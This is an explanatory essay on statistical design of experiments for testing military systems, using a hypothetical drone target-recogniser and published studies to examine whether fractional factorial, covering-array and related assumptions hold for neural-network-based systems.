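# Whether classical test design assumptions hold for military systems built on neural networks

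## What is a designed experiment, and why do armed forces test with them?

Design of experiments (DOE) is a statistical method for choosing which conditions to test, so that a few trials give estimates of the effects of many conditions. Ronald Fisher invented it in the 1920s and 1930s at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London. During the Second World War, Besse Day used it to find the cause of bad welds at a US naval shipyard (Telford, *A Brief Introduction to Design of Experiments*, 2007). The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the operational trials of major American weapons and reports on them to Congress. DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments* (2010) defines a designed experiment as a test planned specifically to determine the effect of one or more factors on one or more measured responses.

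A military system has to work in far more conditions than anyone can pay to test. *Raising the Bar* (Hutto, 2010) lists twelve conditions for a GPS-guided parachute that delivers supplies, among them the aircraft, terrain, weather and altitude. Each has two to four settings, which together make 139,968 combinations. Testing each combination once, at ten drops a day, would take 38 years. A designed experiment instead uses a small, chosen set of trials and fits a model to the results to estimate performance in the untested combinations. This works only if performance varies in a fairly simple way between the tested conditions. Engineers have often had good reason to expect that of radars and missiles, but they have less reason to assume it of systems built on neural networks.

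A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the results to the next layer. Engineers train the network by running examples through it, measuring the error and using an algorithm to adjust the weights until the error is small. A perception network turns sensor data, such as the pixels of an image, into an estimate of what is there. A control network turns data about a vehicle and its surroundings into a command, such as a rudder angle or a throttle setting. A tester can score a perception network one image at a time, but each command from a control network changes its next input, so a small error early in a run can grow.

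### A target recogniser with seven factors

In an invented example, a drone's perception network has to recognise military vehicles in camera images, and the testers suspect that seven conditions affect how well it does this. In design of experiments (DOE), each condition is a factor, and the values the testers set it to are its levels.

| Label | Factor | Low level (−) | High level (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
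| A | Range | 1 km | 3 km |
| B | Depression angle (how steeply the camera looks down) | 15° | 45° |
| C | Sun angle above the horizon | 20° | 60° |
| D | Haze | clear | hazy |
| E | Camouflage | none | net |
| F | Target type | tank | truck |
| G | Background clutter | open field | edge of a village |

The response is whatever the testers measure in each run. Here it is the detection probability, which they estimate from the share of images in one drone pass where the network finds the vehicle and names it correctly. Seven factors at two levels each have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, which together make up the factor space. The combinations that the testers run are the design points, and a full factorial design includes all 128.

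The main effect of haze is the average response over the hazy runs minus the average over the clear ones. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Suppose that haze lowers the detection probability from 0.95 to 0.90 at short range, and from 0.85 to 0.50 at long range. The main effect of haze is the average of those two changes, −0.20. The interaction between range and haze is half the difference between them, −0.15. Adding the separate effects of distance and haze, as measured from the short, clear condition, would predict a probability of 0.80 for a distant target in haze, when it is actually 0.50.

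Telford writes the response as a polynomial, in which each x is −1 or +1 according to the level of a factor:

Y = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ βᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

The first term is the overall mean. Terms with one x represent the main effects, terms with two represent the two-factor interactions, and so on. The number of factors in an interaction is called its order. Each effect's coefficient is half the corresponding difference of averages, because going from −1 to +1 is a step of two. For the recogniser, the full polynomial has 128 terms: the mean, 7 main effects, 21 two-factor interactions, and 99 interactions of three or more factors. Most of the information from a full factorial is therefore about these higher-order interactions, which testers usually expect to be tiny.

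### Sixteen runs in place of 128

A fractional factorial design tests only a chosen fraction of the possible factor combinations. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs* (Box and Hunter, 1961) sets out the version in which each factor has two levels. The handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the recipe in *Confounding (also called aliasing)* and the pages after it, with a catalogue of designs that includes one for seven factors in 16 runs. For that design, the tester first writes down all 16 combinations of four factors, A to D, with each level coded as + or −. The tester then multiplies signs to set the levels of the other three factors: E = A×B×C, F = B×C×D and G = A×C×D.

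The table lists the factors that are high (+) in each run. The others are low (−).

| Run | High factors, haze low | Run | High factors, haze high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9 | D, F, G |
| 2 | A, E, G | 10 | A, D, E, F |
| 3 | B, E, F | 11 | B, D, E, G |
| 4 | A, B, F, G | 12 | A, B, D |
| 5 | C, E, F, G | 13 | C, D, E |
| 6 | A, C, F | 14 | A, C, D, G |
| 7 | B, C, G | 15 | B, C, D, F |
| 8 | A, B, C, E | 16 | all seven |

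Each factor is high in eight runs and low in the other eight. Within the eight hazy runs, every other factor is high four times and low four times, and the same is true within the eight clear runs. When the tester subtracts one group's average from the other's, the main effects of the other six factors cancel, leaving an estimate of the main effect of haze. The tester can estimate all seven main effects this way from the same sixteen runs.

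Using fewer runs makes some effects impossible to separate, a problem statisticians call aliasing. In every run, the product of the signs for range and haze equals the product for camouflage and target type, and also the product for sun angle and clutter. These three interactions therefore change together, and the tester can estimate only their sum. A large value might mean that haze hurts performance more at long range, or that a net hides a truck better than a tank. A value near zero might mean that two real interactions have cancelled. All 21 two-factor interactions fall into seven such groups of three. Main effects are easier to interpret because each is aliased only with interactions of three or more factors, which the tester assumes are negligible. For example, one of the aliases of range is the interaction of depression angle, sun angle and camouflage.

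Jones and Montgomery (2010), in *Alternatives to resolution IV screening designs in 16 runs*, say that designs of this type are in standard use for six to eight factors, and that experimenters frequently need more runs to determine which interaction they have found. According to Telford, separating all the two-factor interactions of seven factors from one another at the outset takes 64 runs. She reports that some practitioners use only a quarter of their resources on the first experiment, partly for this reason.

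### Noise, order and the number of runs

Two passes over the same target in the same conditions rarely give the same result. Replication means repeating a condition, including the initial setup, to measure this variation and reduce its effect by averaging. For the recogniser, that would mean making a new pass after the crew has parked the vehicle again. Feeding in the same image twice doesn't measure the variation, because an ordinary recognition network returns the same answer both times.

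Randomisation means running the design points in random order. If the testers flew all the clear runs in the first week and all the hazy ones in the second, they would mistake the effect of dust building up on the lens for an effect of haze. In an example from training slides in DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), a crew fires all its short-range shots first and improves with practice, so the weapon appears to be better at long range. Testers cannot set haze at random, however. For factors that are hard to vary, statisticians use a split-plot design, which keeps such a factor fixed over a group of runs.

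Statistical power is the probability that a test will reveal an effect of a given size when the effect is real, and it is often lower than people expect. In Hutto's example, the parachute system must arrive 80 per cent of the time, and testers make ten drops and reject it after four or more misses. They will wrongly reject a good system about one time in ten. If the true rate is only 70 per cent, they will wrongly accept the system about 65 per cent of the time, so the test's power is 35 per cent. More drops would raise the power, and so would a better measurement. DOT&E advises testers to record miss distance instead of hit or miss, because a continuous measurement gives more information per shot.

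### What the method replaced

Hutto lists three older habits among testers: changing one factor at a time, trying a few typical cases (best, worst and nominal), and "Do What We Did Last Time". Testers can't trace a bad result to its cause from typical cases, because many factors differ between the best case and the worst. Changing one factor at a time isolates causes but uses test passes inefficiently. For the recogniser, the same sixteen passes would cover a baseline and seven variations, with two passes for each. Each effect would then be estimated by comparing two passes with two others, whereas the factorial design compares eight with eight and so halves the standard error.

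Changing one factor at a time also misses interactions. The DOT&E slides contain a 16-run missile example with four factors: range, altitude, airspeed, and whether the missile is the new or the old variant. The average miss distance is roughly equal for three of the four combinations of range and airspeed, but about four times as large for long range at high airspeed. A tester who started from short range and low airspeed and changed one factor at a time would have concluded that neither range nor airspeed affected miss distance.

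American defence testers were slow to act on this. Warner (2013), in *Report on the Test Science Roadmap*, dates the pressure for change to 1998, when the National Research Council found that they were not making full use of modern statistics. In 2009 the heads of the services' test agencies signed DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2009), an agreement that endorsed DOE for serious consideration in every test programme. Guidance issued the following year specified what their test plans had to contain, including factors, levels and power. Compliance was uneven, and DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013) is a complaint to the Navy's test force, though it acknowledges that all the agencies had adopted DOE to some degree.

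By the end of the decade the method was routine. Wojton, Avery and Simpson (2019), in *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later*, counted 503 courses in statistics and DOE since 2007, with 7,313 students. They also cite a contractor's estimate that a designed vibration test for missiles on the F-35 fighter saved $15 million. Savings are not the main argument for the method, and the 2009 agreement had warned that DOE would not necessarily reduce the resources a test needs. Wojton and colleagues rated progress as minimal in deciding how much testing artificial intelligence and autonomous systems require.

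Designed experiments serve different purposes at different stages of testing. In developmental testing, while engineers can still change the design, the developer and the government's programme office look for faults and check the system against its specification, mostly in controlled conditions. In operational testing, an independent agency has ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions to learn whether they can carry out their mission with it. Testers can no longer control some factors at this stage. In one DOT&E template, they deliberately vary a factor throughout development but only record it in the initial operational test, because the mission decides its level. Testers therefore have to do much of the work of separating the important factors from the rest early, and DOT&E (2009) instructed its staff to check that early tests were realistic enough to do this. For example,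 a sample plan for a guided weapon in DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* includes 60 runs with the weapon still attached to the aircraft and four live firings in developmental and integrated testing, with a separate design for the operational test.

### A radar test, replanned

Cortes and Ahner, in *Radar Detection Performance Using Design of Experiments*, re-examined a test of a conventional surface radar to see what a designed experiment would have changed. The test had used linked simulations to reproduce conditions at sea and send 1,900 simulated anti-ship missiles towards the radar. For one objective, detection performance, the testers had six factors: three for the target, two for the environment and one for the radar. These gave 96 combinations. The testers wanted 30 runs of each, but those 2,880 runs would have taken 96 hours, and the whole test had only 80. They made 670 runs instead,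 which they chose by informal criteria and scored as pass or fail.

Cortes and Ahner reanalysed the data as a factorial experiment with detection range as the response. They kept five factors because the data on the sixth were incomplete. A 16-run design, half of the 32 possible combinations, was enough to show that three factors dominated. A model with those three, a fourth factor and one interaction accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in detection range. The design's power was modest. With the fifth factor dropped, it had a 37 per cent chance of detecting an effect of one standard deviation of the noise, and an 89 per cent chance of detecting an effect twice that size.

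Larger analyses, with 64 and 192 runs, confirmed the three main effects but not the interaction. The 16 runs had suggested an interaction between factors B and D, the 64 runs suggested B with C and B with E, and the 192 runs suggested only B with E. One factor also had a middle level that the 16-run and 64-run designs left out, and Cortes and Ahner used the runs at that level to check the models' predictions. The average error of the 16-run model was nearly three times that of the 64-run model. They concluded that 16 runs would have been enough, with some added at the centre and perhaps a few along the axes. That seems right for finding which factors matter most, but optimistic for predicting detection range at untested settings. On a second radar, factor D had a small but statistically significant main effect, which it had not shown on the first.

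## What must be true of a system for a small test design to work?

Cortes and Ahner's 16-run model of the radar picked out the important factors but predicted poorly at a level it had left out. Finding the factors that matter and predicting the response between tested settings depend on different assumptions about the system. Yu and Joseph (2024), in *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote*, write the result of run i as

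yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the combination of factor levels in that run, f is the system's true average response, and εᵢ is random error. Sparsity, hierarchy, heredity and smoothness are assumptions about f. Testers also assume that the errors are independent with constant variance and that f stays the same throughout the test.

### The assumptions one by one

Effect sparsity means that few of the possible effects are large. The target recogniser's polynomial has 127 effects besides the mean, and 16 runs can separate at most 15 of them. The tester therefore has to assume that most of the 127 are close to zero. Experimenters call an effect active when noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

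Effect hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which in turn tend to be larger than interactions of three or more factors. The recogniser's 16-run design relies on this to estimate the main effects. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) uses hierarchy and sparsity together to justify running a fraction instead of the full factorial.

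Effect heredity links an interaction to the main effects of its factors. Yu and Joseph distinguish a strong form, in which a two-factor interaction is active only if both factors have active main effects, from a weak form, in which it is active only if at least one does. According to the statistical software company JMP (2026), strong heredity for a three-factor interaction requires all three main effects and all three two-factor interactions, while weak heredity requires one of the main effects and one two-factor interaction involving that factor.

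Simple algebra gives a reason to expect heredity. Suppose the response depends only on the product (range − 2 km) × (sun angle − 40°). Multiplying this out gives separate terms for range and sun angle as well as their product. Both main effects vanish only if the tester happens to centre the range levels on exactly 2 km and the sun angle levels on exactly 40°.

Smoothness means that f changes gradually between neighbouring settings, so results at the design points limit the values f can take between them. A model with only two levels of a numerical factor relies on the stronger assumption that the response follows a straight line between them.

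The errors should average zero, have about the same spread in every run and be independent of one another. Yu and Joseph also assume that the errors are normally distributed. Detection probabilities fit these assumptions badly, partly because the spread changes with the true probability. With 100 independent images per pass, the standard error is 0.022 when the true probability is 0.95, and 0.050 when it is 0.50. Consecutive frames of one parked tank are not independent, so 100 of them give less information than 100 separate looks. Statisticians can correct for both problems if they know about them. A failure that comes and goes under the same conditions is harder to deal with. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, warn that faults in learned systems are not necessarily reproducible, so one test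 of each combination may not be enough.

Finally, the system must stay the same throughout the test. If engineers retrain the recogniser after the eighth pass, the 16 results describe two different functions, and comparing high runs with low runs mixes each factor's effect with the effect of retraining. The list of factors must also include the conditions that matter. A missing condition either stays at one value throughout, so the results hold only for that value, or varies from run to run and adds to the noise.

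Cody and colleagues encountered the problem of a missing factor when they tested a network trained on upright handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell from 99 per cent on upright digits to 17 per cent on digits turned by 90 degrees. They described each image by which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop and how much ink it contained, none of which changes much when the image turns. Their measure of how far the test images differed from the training images did not correlate with the network's errors until they added a factor that changed with rotation.

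### A failure that needs three conditions

The recogniser's 16-run design sets camouflage by the rule E = A×B×C. Suppose the true detection probability is 0.95, but falls to 0.15 when range, depression angle and sun angle are all high. Haze, camouflage, target type and clutter have no effect. Leaving noise aside, the detection probability falls only in runs 8 and 16.

Both of those runs are among the eight at long range, so the long-range average is (6 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.15)/8 = 0.75, compared with 0.95 at short range. The estimated effect of range is therefore −0.20. The same arithmetic gives −0.20 for depression angle and sun angle. It also gives −0.20 for camouflage, because in this design the target is under a net in both bad runs.

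| Factor | Average of 8 high runs | Average of 8 low runs | Estimated main effect | True main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, range | 0.75 | 0.95 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| B, depression angle | 0.75 | 0.95 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| C, sun angle | 0.75 | 0.95 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| D, haze | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| E, camouflage | 0.75 | 0.95 | −0.20 | 0 |
| F, target type | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| G, clutter | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

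The polynomial shows which assumption has failed. With each level coded −1 or +1, the true response is

f = 0.95 − 0.1(1 + A)(1 + B)(1 + C)

This multiplies out to three main effects, three two-factor interactions and one three-factor interaction, all the same size. Only seven of the 127 effects are active, so the response is sparse. It also obeys strong heredity, since every component of the three-factor interaction is active. Hierarchy fails because the three-factor interaction is as large as any main effect. The tester attributes this interaction to camouflage.

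A model with only the four apparent main effects predicts a detection probability of 0.65 when range, depression angle and sun angle are high and the target has no net. The true value is 0.15. With all four factors low, the same model predicts 1.25, which ought to make the tester suspect the model because a probability cannot exceed 1.

More careful analysis of the same data doesn't always help. A, B, C and E are all high in the two bad runs, and no other run has more than two of them high. The failure might need A, B and C, or A, B and E, or A, C and E, or B, C and E, or all four. All five explanations predict the same 16 results. Wu (2017), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, shows that experimenters can sometimes separate aliased effects without further runs, by replacing a main effect and an interaction with the effect of one factor at a single level of another. In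 a filtration experiment, this reduced five significant effects to three, with a similar fit. The method works by finding a simpler description, but four of the five explanations here are equally simple. One more pass, with A, B and C high and no net, would show whether camouflage plays a part.

The test did at least produce the failure. Every combination of settings for any three factors occurs exactly twice in the 16 runs, so a failure that depends on three conditions must occur in the test. Five factors have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and 16 runs can cover at most half of them. This design covers exactly half for any choice of five factors, because any five include four whose signs multiply to plus in every run. For A, B, C, D and E, the rule is A×B×C×E = +, and the design never includes any of the 16 combinations that break it. A failure that needs one particular combination of five settings,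 picked at random, therefore has an even chance of never occurring in the test.

### What can happen between two settings

Even a full factorial design leaves gaps between the levels of a numerical factor. Suppose that a tester measures the response without error at two ranges, a and b, which are a distance h apart, and draws a straight line L between the results. If f has a continuous second derivative f″, which measures how sharply the curve bends, then the error of the line anywhere in the gap is at most

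|f(x) − L(x)| ≤ (h²/8) max|f″|

The proof starts by choosing, for any point x inside the gap, a number K that makes f(t) − L(t) − K(t − a)(t − b) equal zero at t = x. This function is also zero at a and b, so it has three zeros. Its slope is therefore zero at two points, one between each neighboring pair of zeros, and its second derivative, f″ − 2K, is zero at some point ξ between those two points. Therefore K = f″(ξ)/2, and the error at x is ½f″(ξ)(x − a)(x − b). The absolute value of (x − a)(x − b) is largest halfway across the gap, where it equals h²/4, and this gives the bound.

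For the recogniser, suppose that the size of f″ never exceeds 0.2 per square kilometre. Tests at 1 km and 3 km leave an error of at most 0.1. An extra test at 2 km cuts this limit to 0.025, and tests every 500 m cut it to about 0.006. Halving the spacing divides the possible error by four, so a modest number of extra tests can make it much smaller when the response is smooth.

This guarantee does not hold if the response has a jump. Suppose detection probability is 0.9 up to a range of 2.49 km and 0.3 beyond it. The table gives the straight line's largest error in the gap that contains the jump.

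| Spacing of tests | Tests on either side of the jump | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 2.0 and 3.0 km | 0.31 |
| 500 m | 2.0 and 2.5 km | 0.59 |
| 100 m | 2.4 and 2.5 km | 0.54 |

Closer tests make the largest error bigger in this example. In general, the line's largest error is the size of the jump multiplied by the larger of the two fractions into which the jump divides the gap between tests. However small the spacing, this error is at least half the jump, and it approaches the full size of the jump when a test falls just beside it. Closer spacing does narrow the stretch of range that the tester gets wrong, here from 1 km to 100 m, so the average error over all ranges falls roughly in proportion to the spacing.

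A steep but continuous drop is between these cases. If the response falls by J over a width w, with f″ constant in each half and opposite in sign, the largest value of |f″| is 4J/w². The error bound becomes Jh²/(2w²), so a spacing h equal to w guarantees only that the error is at most J/2. If detection collapses over 10 m of range, even that guarantee requires testing at 201 ranges between 1 km and 3 km.

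Smoothness and hierarchy are closely related. Wu compares a main effect to a first derivative and a two-factor interaction to a second derivative, because an interaction is a difference between two differences. When the response curves little over the tested region, both the interpolation error and the interactions tend to be small.

Yu and Joseph make the connection exact with a statistical model. They treat f as a Gaussian process, a random function whose values are more strongly correlated at settings that are closer together. Joseph and a colleague had shown earlier that such a model implies hierarchy and heredity when the correlation is a product of one term for each factor.

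Let ρ be the correlation between the responses at the low and high levels of a two-level factor when the other factors are held fixed, and assume it is the same for all seven factors. The average of the two responses has a variance proportional to 1 + ρ, and half their difference has a variance proportional to 1 − ρ. Adding a factor to an effect replaces an average with a half-difference, which multiplies the variance of the coefficient by (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.8 this ratio is 1/9, so a typical two-factor interaction is one third the size of a typical main effect. With ρ = 0, all 128 coefficients have the same typical size, and a tester who makes only a small fraction of the runs can't learn much about the rest.

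The tester's choice of levels affects ρ. Responses at levels that are far apart are less strongly correlated, so a system that satisfies hierarchy over a narrow range of conditions can violate it over a wide one.

### How often published experiments meet the assumptions

*Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (Li, Sudarsanam and Frey, 2006) analysed published experiments with two-level factors to measure how common these patterns are. It found that 41 per cent of main effects and 11 per cent of two-factor interactions were active, and that the median main effect was about four times the size of the median interaction. *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs*, by Weese, Ockuly and colleagues, compares these results with its own from a later sample. At Li and colleagues' rates, a seven-factor experiment would have about three active main effects and two active interactions out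 of 21, which a 16-run design can usually handle.

Their figures also show how much heredity helps testers. An interaction was active 33 per cent of the time when both of its factors had active main effects, 4.5 per cent when one did and 0.48 per cent when neither did. Suppose the 16 runs show active main effects for range and haze only, and a large value for the sum of three aliased interactions: range with haze, camouflage with target type, and sun angle with clutter. At these rates, the interaction of range with haze is about 70 times as likely to be active as either of the others. Testers would usually attribute the large value to that interaction, and the rates support doing so if the system resembles those in the sample.

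Weese and colleagues studied response surface experiments, which use at least three levels of each factor to measure curvature. They selected 134 papers, published between 1990 and 2014, from more than 24,000 search results. The papers reported 263 responses to between two and seven factors. Effects were counted as active if they were significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. By that measure, 58 per cent of main effects, 21 per cent of interactions and 45 per cent of quadratic effects (which represent curvature in a single factor) were active. Of the active interactions, 65 per cent involved two factors with active main effects, 30 per cent involved one and 5 per cent involved none.

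These results support hierarchy and heredity but not sparsity of main effects, since more than half of the main effects were active. This may be partly because the experimenters in 48 of the papers mentioned an earlier screening experiment, which would have removed factors with little effect.

The quadratic effects are more worrying for two-level designs, because in 27 per cent of cases an active quadratic effect belonged to a factor with no active main effect. Weese and colleagues' worked example is a 13-run experiment on how two salts affect a bacterium's production of an enzyme. Enzyme activity was 2.1 at the lowest concentration of sodium chloride and 2.4 at the highest, but it averaged 3.24 in the middle. Sodium chloride's main effect was indistinguishable from zero, while its quadratic effect was the largest in the experiment. A tester who used only a low and a high level would probably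 have dropped sodium chloride. A few runs at the centre of the design would have shown the curvature, though not which factor caused it.

Quadratic surfaces were often too simple as well. A standard test found significant lack of fit for 89 of the 263 responses, or about a third. In those cases the usual polynomial missed some real feature of the response, not necessarily a jump, even in experiments whose designers had chosen few factors and intended to fit that polynomial.

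Both samples consist of published experiments, and Weese and colleagues name unpublished results as a possible source of bias. The experiments in their sample had a median of 20 runs, so small but real effects could easily have failed to reach significance. Neither study singled out weapons or neural networks. Their percentages are reasonable starting guesses for a process similar to those in the published experiments, but they are not evidence about a network that processes images.

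### How many factors it takes to trigger a software failure

Software researchers have counted how many conditions must occur together before a program fails. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* adds network software and an aircraft collision-avoidance program. The table shows the percentage of failures that a given number of conditions, or fewer, could trigger.

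| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance program, but the other failures arose naturally. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) lists the four conditions needed for the most complicated medical device failure: the device had administered a dose on demand, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. Tutorial slides from the Austrian research centre SBA Research (2019) add data from several other programs, including the MySQL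 database, and again show no failure that needed more than six variables.

Only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices gave enough detail to count the conditions involved in the failure. Engineers may find it harder to document a failure that involves many conditions, so the uncounted failures could involve more conditions than the ones in the table.

If no failure needs more than t conditions, a covering array that includes every combination of levels of any t factors will trigger every failure at least once. NIST calls such testing effectively exhaustive in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, but adds that it is not guaranteed to find every defect. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also required that the inputs have a small number of distinct values and that the software's behaviour not depend on complicated sequences of events. For a continuous input such as range,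 the tester has to divide it into bands and assume that if the software works at one value in a band, it works at all the others. This is another form of smoothness assumption, since it rules out a jump within a band.

A program whose failures each depend on only a few conditions can still violate effect hierarchy. The recogniser's failure in the worked example needs only three conditions, well within the range that Kuhn and colleagues found, yet it produces a three-factor interaction as large as any main effect. A covering array can therefore work well for a program even when a fractional factorial design would not.

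The structure of conventional code may explain the low counts. A programmer writes branches such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300", and a mistake inside a branch appears only when that branch's conditions hold. NIST analysed 7,685 branching and looping expressions in the software of five airborne systems. About 74 per cent depended on one variable and 99 per cent on four or fewer, though one depended on 19. Failures generally involved more conditions than individual expressions did, presumably because a program may pass through several branches before it reaches the mistake.

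A trained neural network computes its output from weighted sums of many inputs, and nobody writes its decision rules as branches of this kind. None of the programs in these counts was a neural network, so neither the data nor the explanation automatically applies to one. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* page (last updated June 2026) acknowledges that a network's behaviour comes from its training data instead of coded decisions, and describes testing autonomous systems with neural networks as an unsolved problem. It still argues that covering all combinations of five to seven factors can provide high assurance, because nearly all known failures involve no more than six. That is plausible for these systems, but the evidence comes from a different kind of software.

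### Which method needs which assumption

The choice of test method determines how much the tester has to assume. Lenth (2009) explains in *Response-Surface Methods in R, Using rsm* that response surface methods fit a linear or quadratic function to numerical factors and treat categories such as target type separately. A space-filling design spreads its points across the factor space, and a surrogate model then estimates the shape of the response. A surrogate is a statistical model that predicts results at untested settings with little computation.

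Miller (2023), in *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation*, recommends space-filling designs for military simulations, where runs are usually cheaper than in live tests. In his example, a simulator predicts how far a paper aeroplane will fly from its launch speed, launch angle and model. The true response has ridges and several peaks, which a typical design for a linear model would miss. A Gaussian process fitted to data from a 300-run space-filling design reproduced them.

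For simulations that always return the same answer for the same inputs, Miller recommends a Gaussian process as the surrogate when the output is continuous, and a decision tree or nearest-neighbour rule when it is a category such as hit or miss. For noisy outputs, he recommends a generalised additive model, which adds together a separate curve for each factor and is easier to interpret. The basic form of this model leaves out interactions between factors. A decision tree can represent a jump in the output, but there must be enough test points near the jump to locate it.

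All the methods in the table require a system that stays fixed during the test and afterwards.

| Method | What it provides | Assumption about effects | Assumption about smoothness | Assumption about runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional factorial | Main effects and some interactions | Sparsity and hierarchy; heredity helps to choose between aliased interactions | None at the tested levels; a nearly straight line to predict between them | Independent errors of similar size |
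| Response surface | A curved surface over a few numerical factors | Effects above second order are negligible | Close to a quadratic | Independent errors of similar size |
| Space-filling design with a surrogate | Predictions throughout the factor space | Depends on the surrogate; fewer active factors make the fit easier | The response changes little between neighbouring points, or the surrogate can locate the jumps | No noise, or noise that the surrogate represents correctly |
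| Covering array | Failures that up to t factors trigger | No failure needs more than t factors; hierarchy and heredity are unnecessary | All values within a level behave alike | The failure recurs when its conditions do |
| Random sampling for a mean | Average performance over the conditions of use | None | None | Independent draws from the real conditions of use |

Random sampling requires the fewest assumptions about f because it estimates only an average, not the response at any particular setting. Suppose testers draw 400 sets of conditions at random, in the proportions in which troops will meet them, and score one independent detection attempt in each. If the true average detection probability is 0.9, the standard error of their estimate is √(0.9 × 0.1/400) = 0.015, and a 95 per cent interval extends about three percentage points either side of the estimate. This holds whether seven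 factors or 7,000 affect the recogniser, and whether its response is smooth or full of jumps.

However, the estimate is only as good as the testers' knowledge of the conditions of use, and because it is an average, it can hide failures in rare conditions. A condition that makes up one in every thousand uses has a 67 per cent chance of being absent from all 400 draws, so the recogniser could fail every time in that condition without the test detecting it.

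## What do defence testers say changes when the system contains a neural network?

*Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016), a set of briefing slides from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), presented design of experiments as a general way to ensure adequate coverage of the operational envelope, the range of conditions in which a system should work. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) denied in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that it does so for advanced autonomous systems. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, and wrote for the Pentagon office that oversees developmental testing.

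Sparrow and colleagues argue that an autonomous machine's current inputs, memory contents, mission and available actions combine in too many ways for anyone to test even a representative sample. They also argue that the space of combinations is too complex and nonlinear for DOE to guarantee adequate coverage. In the notation used earlier, they doubt that f is simple enough for a few runs to represent the rest. This objection is stronger than the one about size, because DOE is designed for cases with more combinations than anyone can test.

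The recogniser's 16-run design leaves out half the combinations of any five factors, whatever the system, so it never guaranteed coverage if five-factor interactions matter. Testers of radars accept this gap because they have physical reasons to think such interactions are small. Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers of autonomous software lack comparable reasons, but they base this on how the software works, without measurements.

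They also reject random sampling, which requires testers to sample conditions in the proportions in which troops will meet them. Sparrow and colleagues think nobody is likely to know those proportions for an autonomous system, even with no enemy involved. That seems too sweeping. For a drone that patrols one stretch of coast, records of weather and ship traffic would supply much of the distribution. It would be harder to estimate how the enemy will behave and what situations the machine's own choices will lead it into.

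The testers exempt anti-lock brakes, smart cruise control and hands-free parking from their objection, which apply simple thresholds or combine data from a few sensors. By this standard, a hand-written planner with hundreds of inputs might be harder to test than a small neural network that reads two sensors.

Testing alone was already insufficient for some weapons before neural networks. Sparrow and colleagues point out that armed forces field explosives after analysis has put the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or one in ten million. Demonstrating the one-in-a-million figure by trials alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three million trials without a failure. Engineers instead rely on an argument that combines tests with knowledge of how the device can fail. Sparrow and colleagues want the same kind of argument for autonomous systems, but it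 requires instruments that show whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action.

### The test office changes its mind

By 2023 DOT&E had become much less confident. One of its officials told a committee studying AI testing for the US Air Force that the office's "tried-and-true" test designs were insufficient for fully testing AI-enabled systems, and that it had nothing equivalent to replace them with. He also said the department had very few operational uses of AI to learn from. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) records the exchange but not which statistical assumption he thought had failed.

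The committee worried mainly about systems that change. Air Force testers traditionally finish developmental testing, move on to operational testing and then hand over a finished product. Developers of AI systems keep retraining their models, so a test result may describe a version no longer in use. The committee agreed with DOT&E that any substantive update to a system performing critical missions should pass a short operational test before troops receive it. Frequent retraining is a problem for every test method, especially one whose runs may take months to arrange.

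A companion chapter, the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), attributes the randomness in test results to variation in the inputs. Most current models are deterministic once trained, so the same input gives the same output. In the field, however, inputs vary because of sensor noise, lost data, faulty equipment and the weather. Any sensing system faces these disturbances, but for many AI models nobody has a good theory of how the models will respond, and their failures are often brittle and hard to anticipate.

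This affects the error term in the usual statistical model. For a deterministic network, the disturbance δ enters before the function does its work, so the tester observes f(x + δ) instead of f(x) + ε. If f is smooth and δ is small, then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)δ

The result is close to the textbook case, except that the spread depends on the slope f′(x) and so differs between settings. If f jumps close to x, the approximation fails. Suppose a recogniser scores 0.9 on one side of the jump and 0.3 on the other, and small variations put half the passes on each side. The average is 0.6, a score that no single pass produces. A tester who assumed normally distributed errors would report a mediocre, very noisy system and miss the useful finding, which is that a small variation can drop the score from 0.9 to 0.3.

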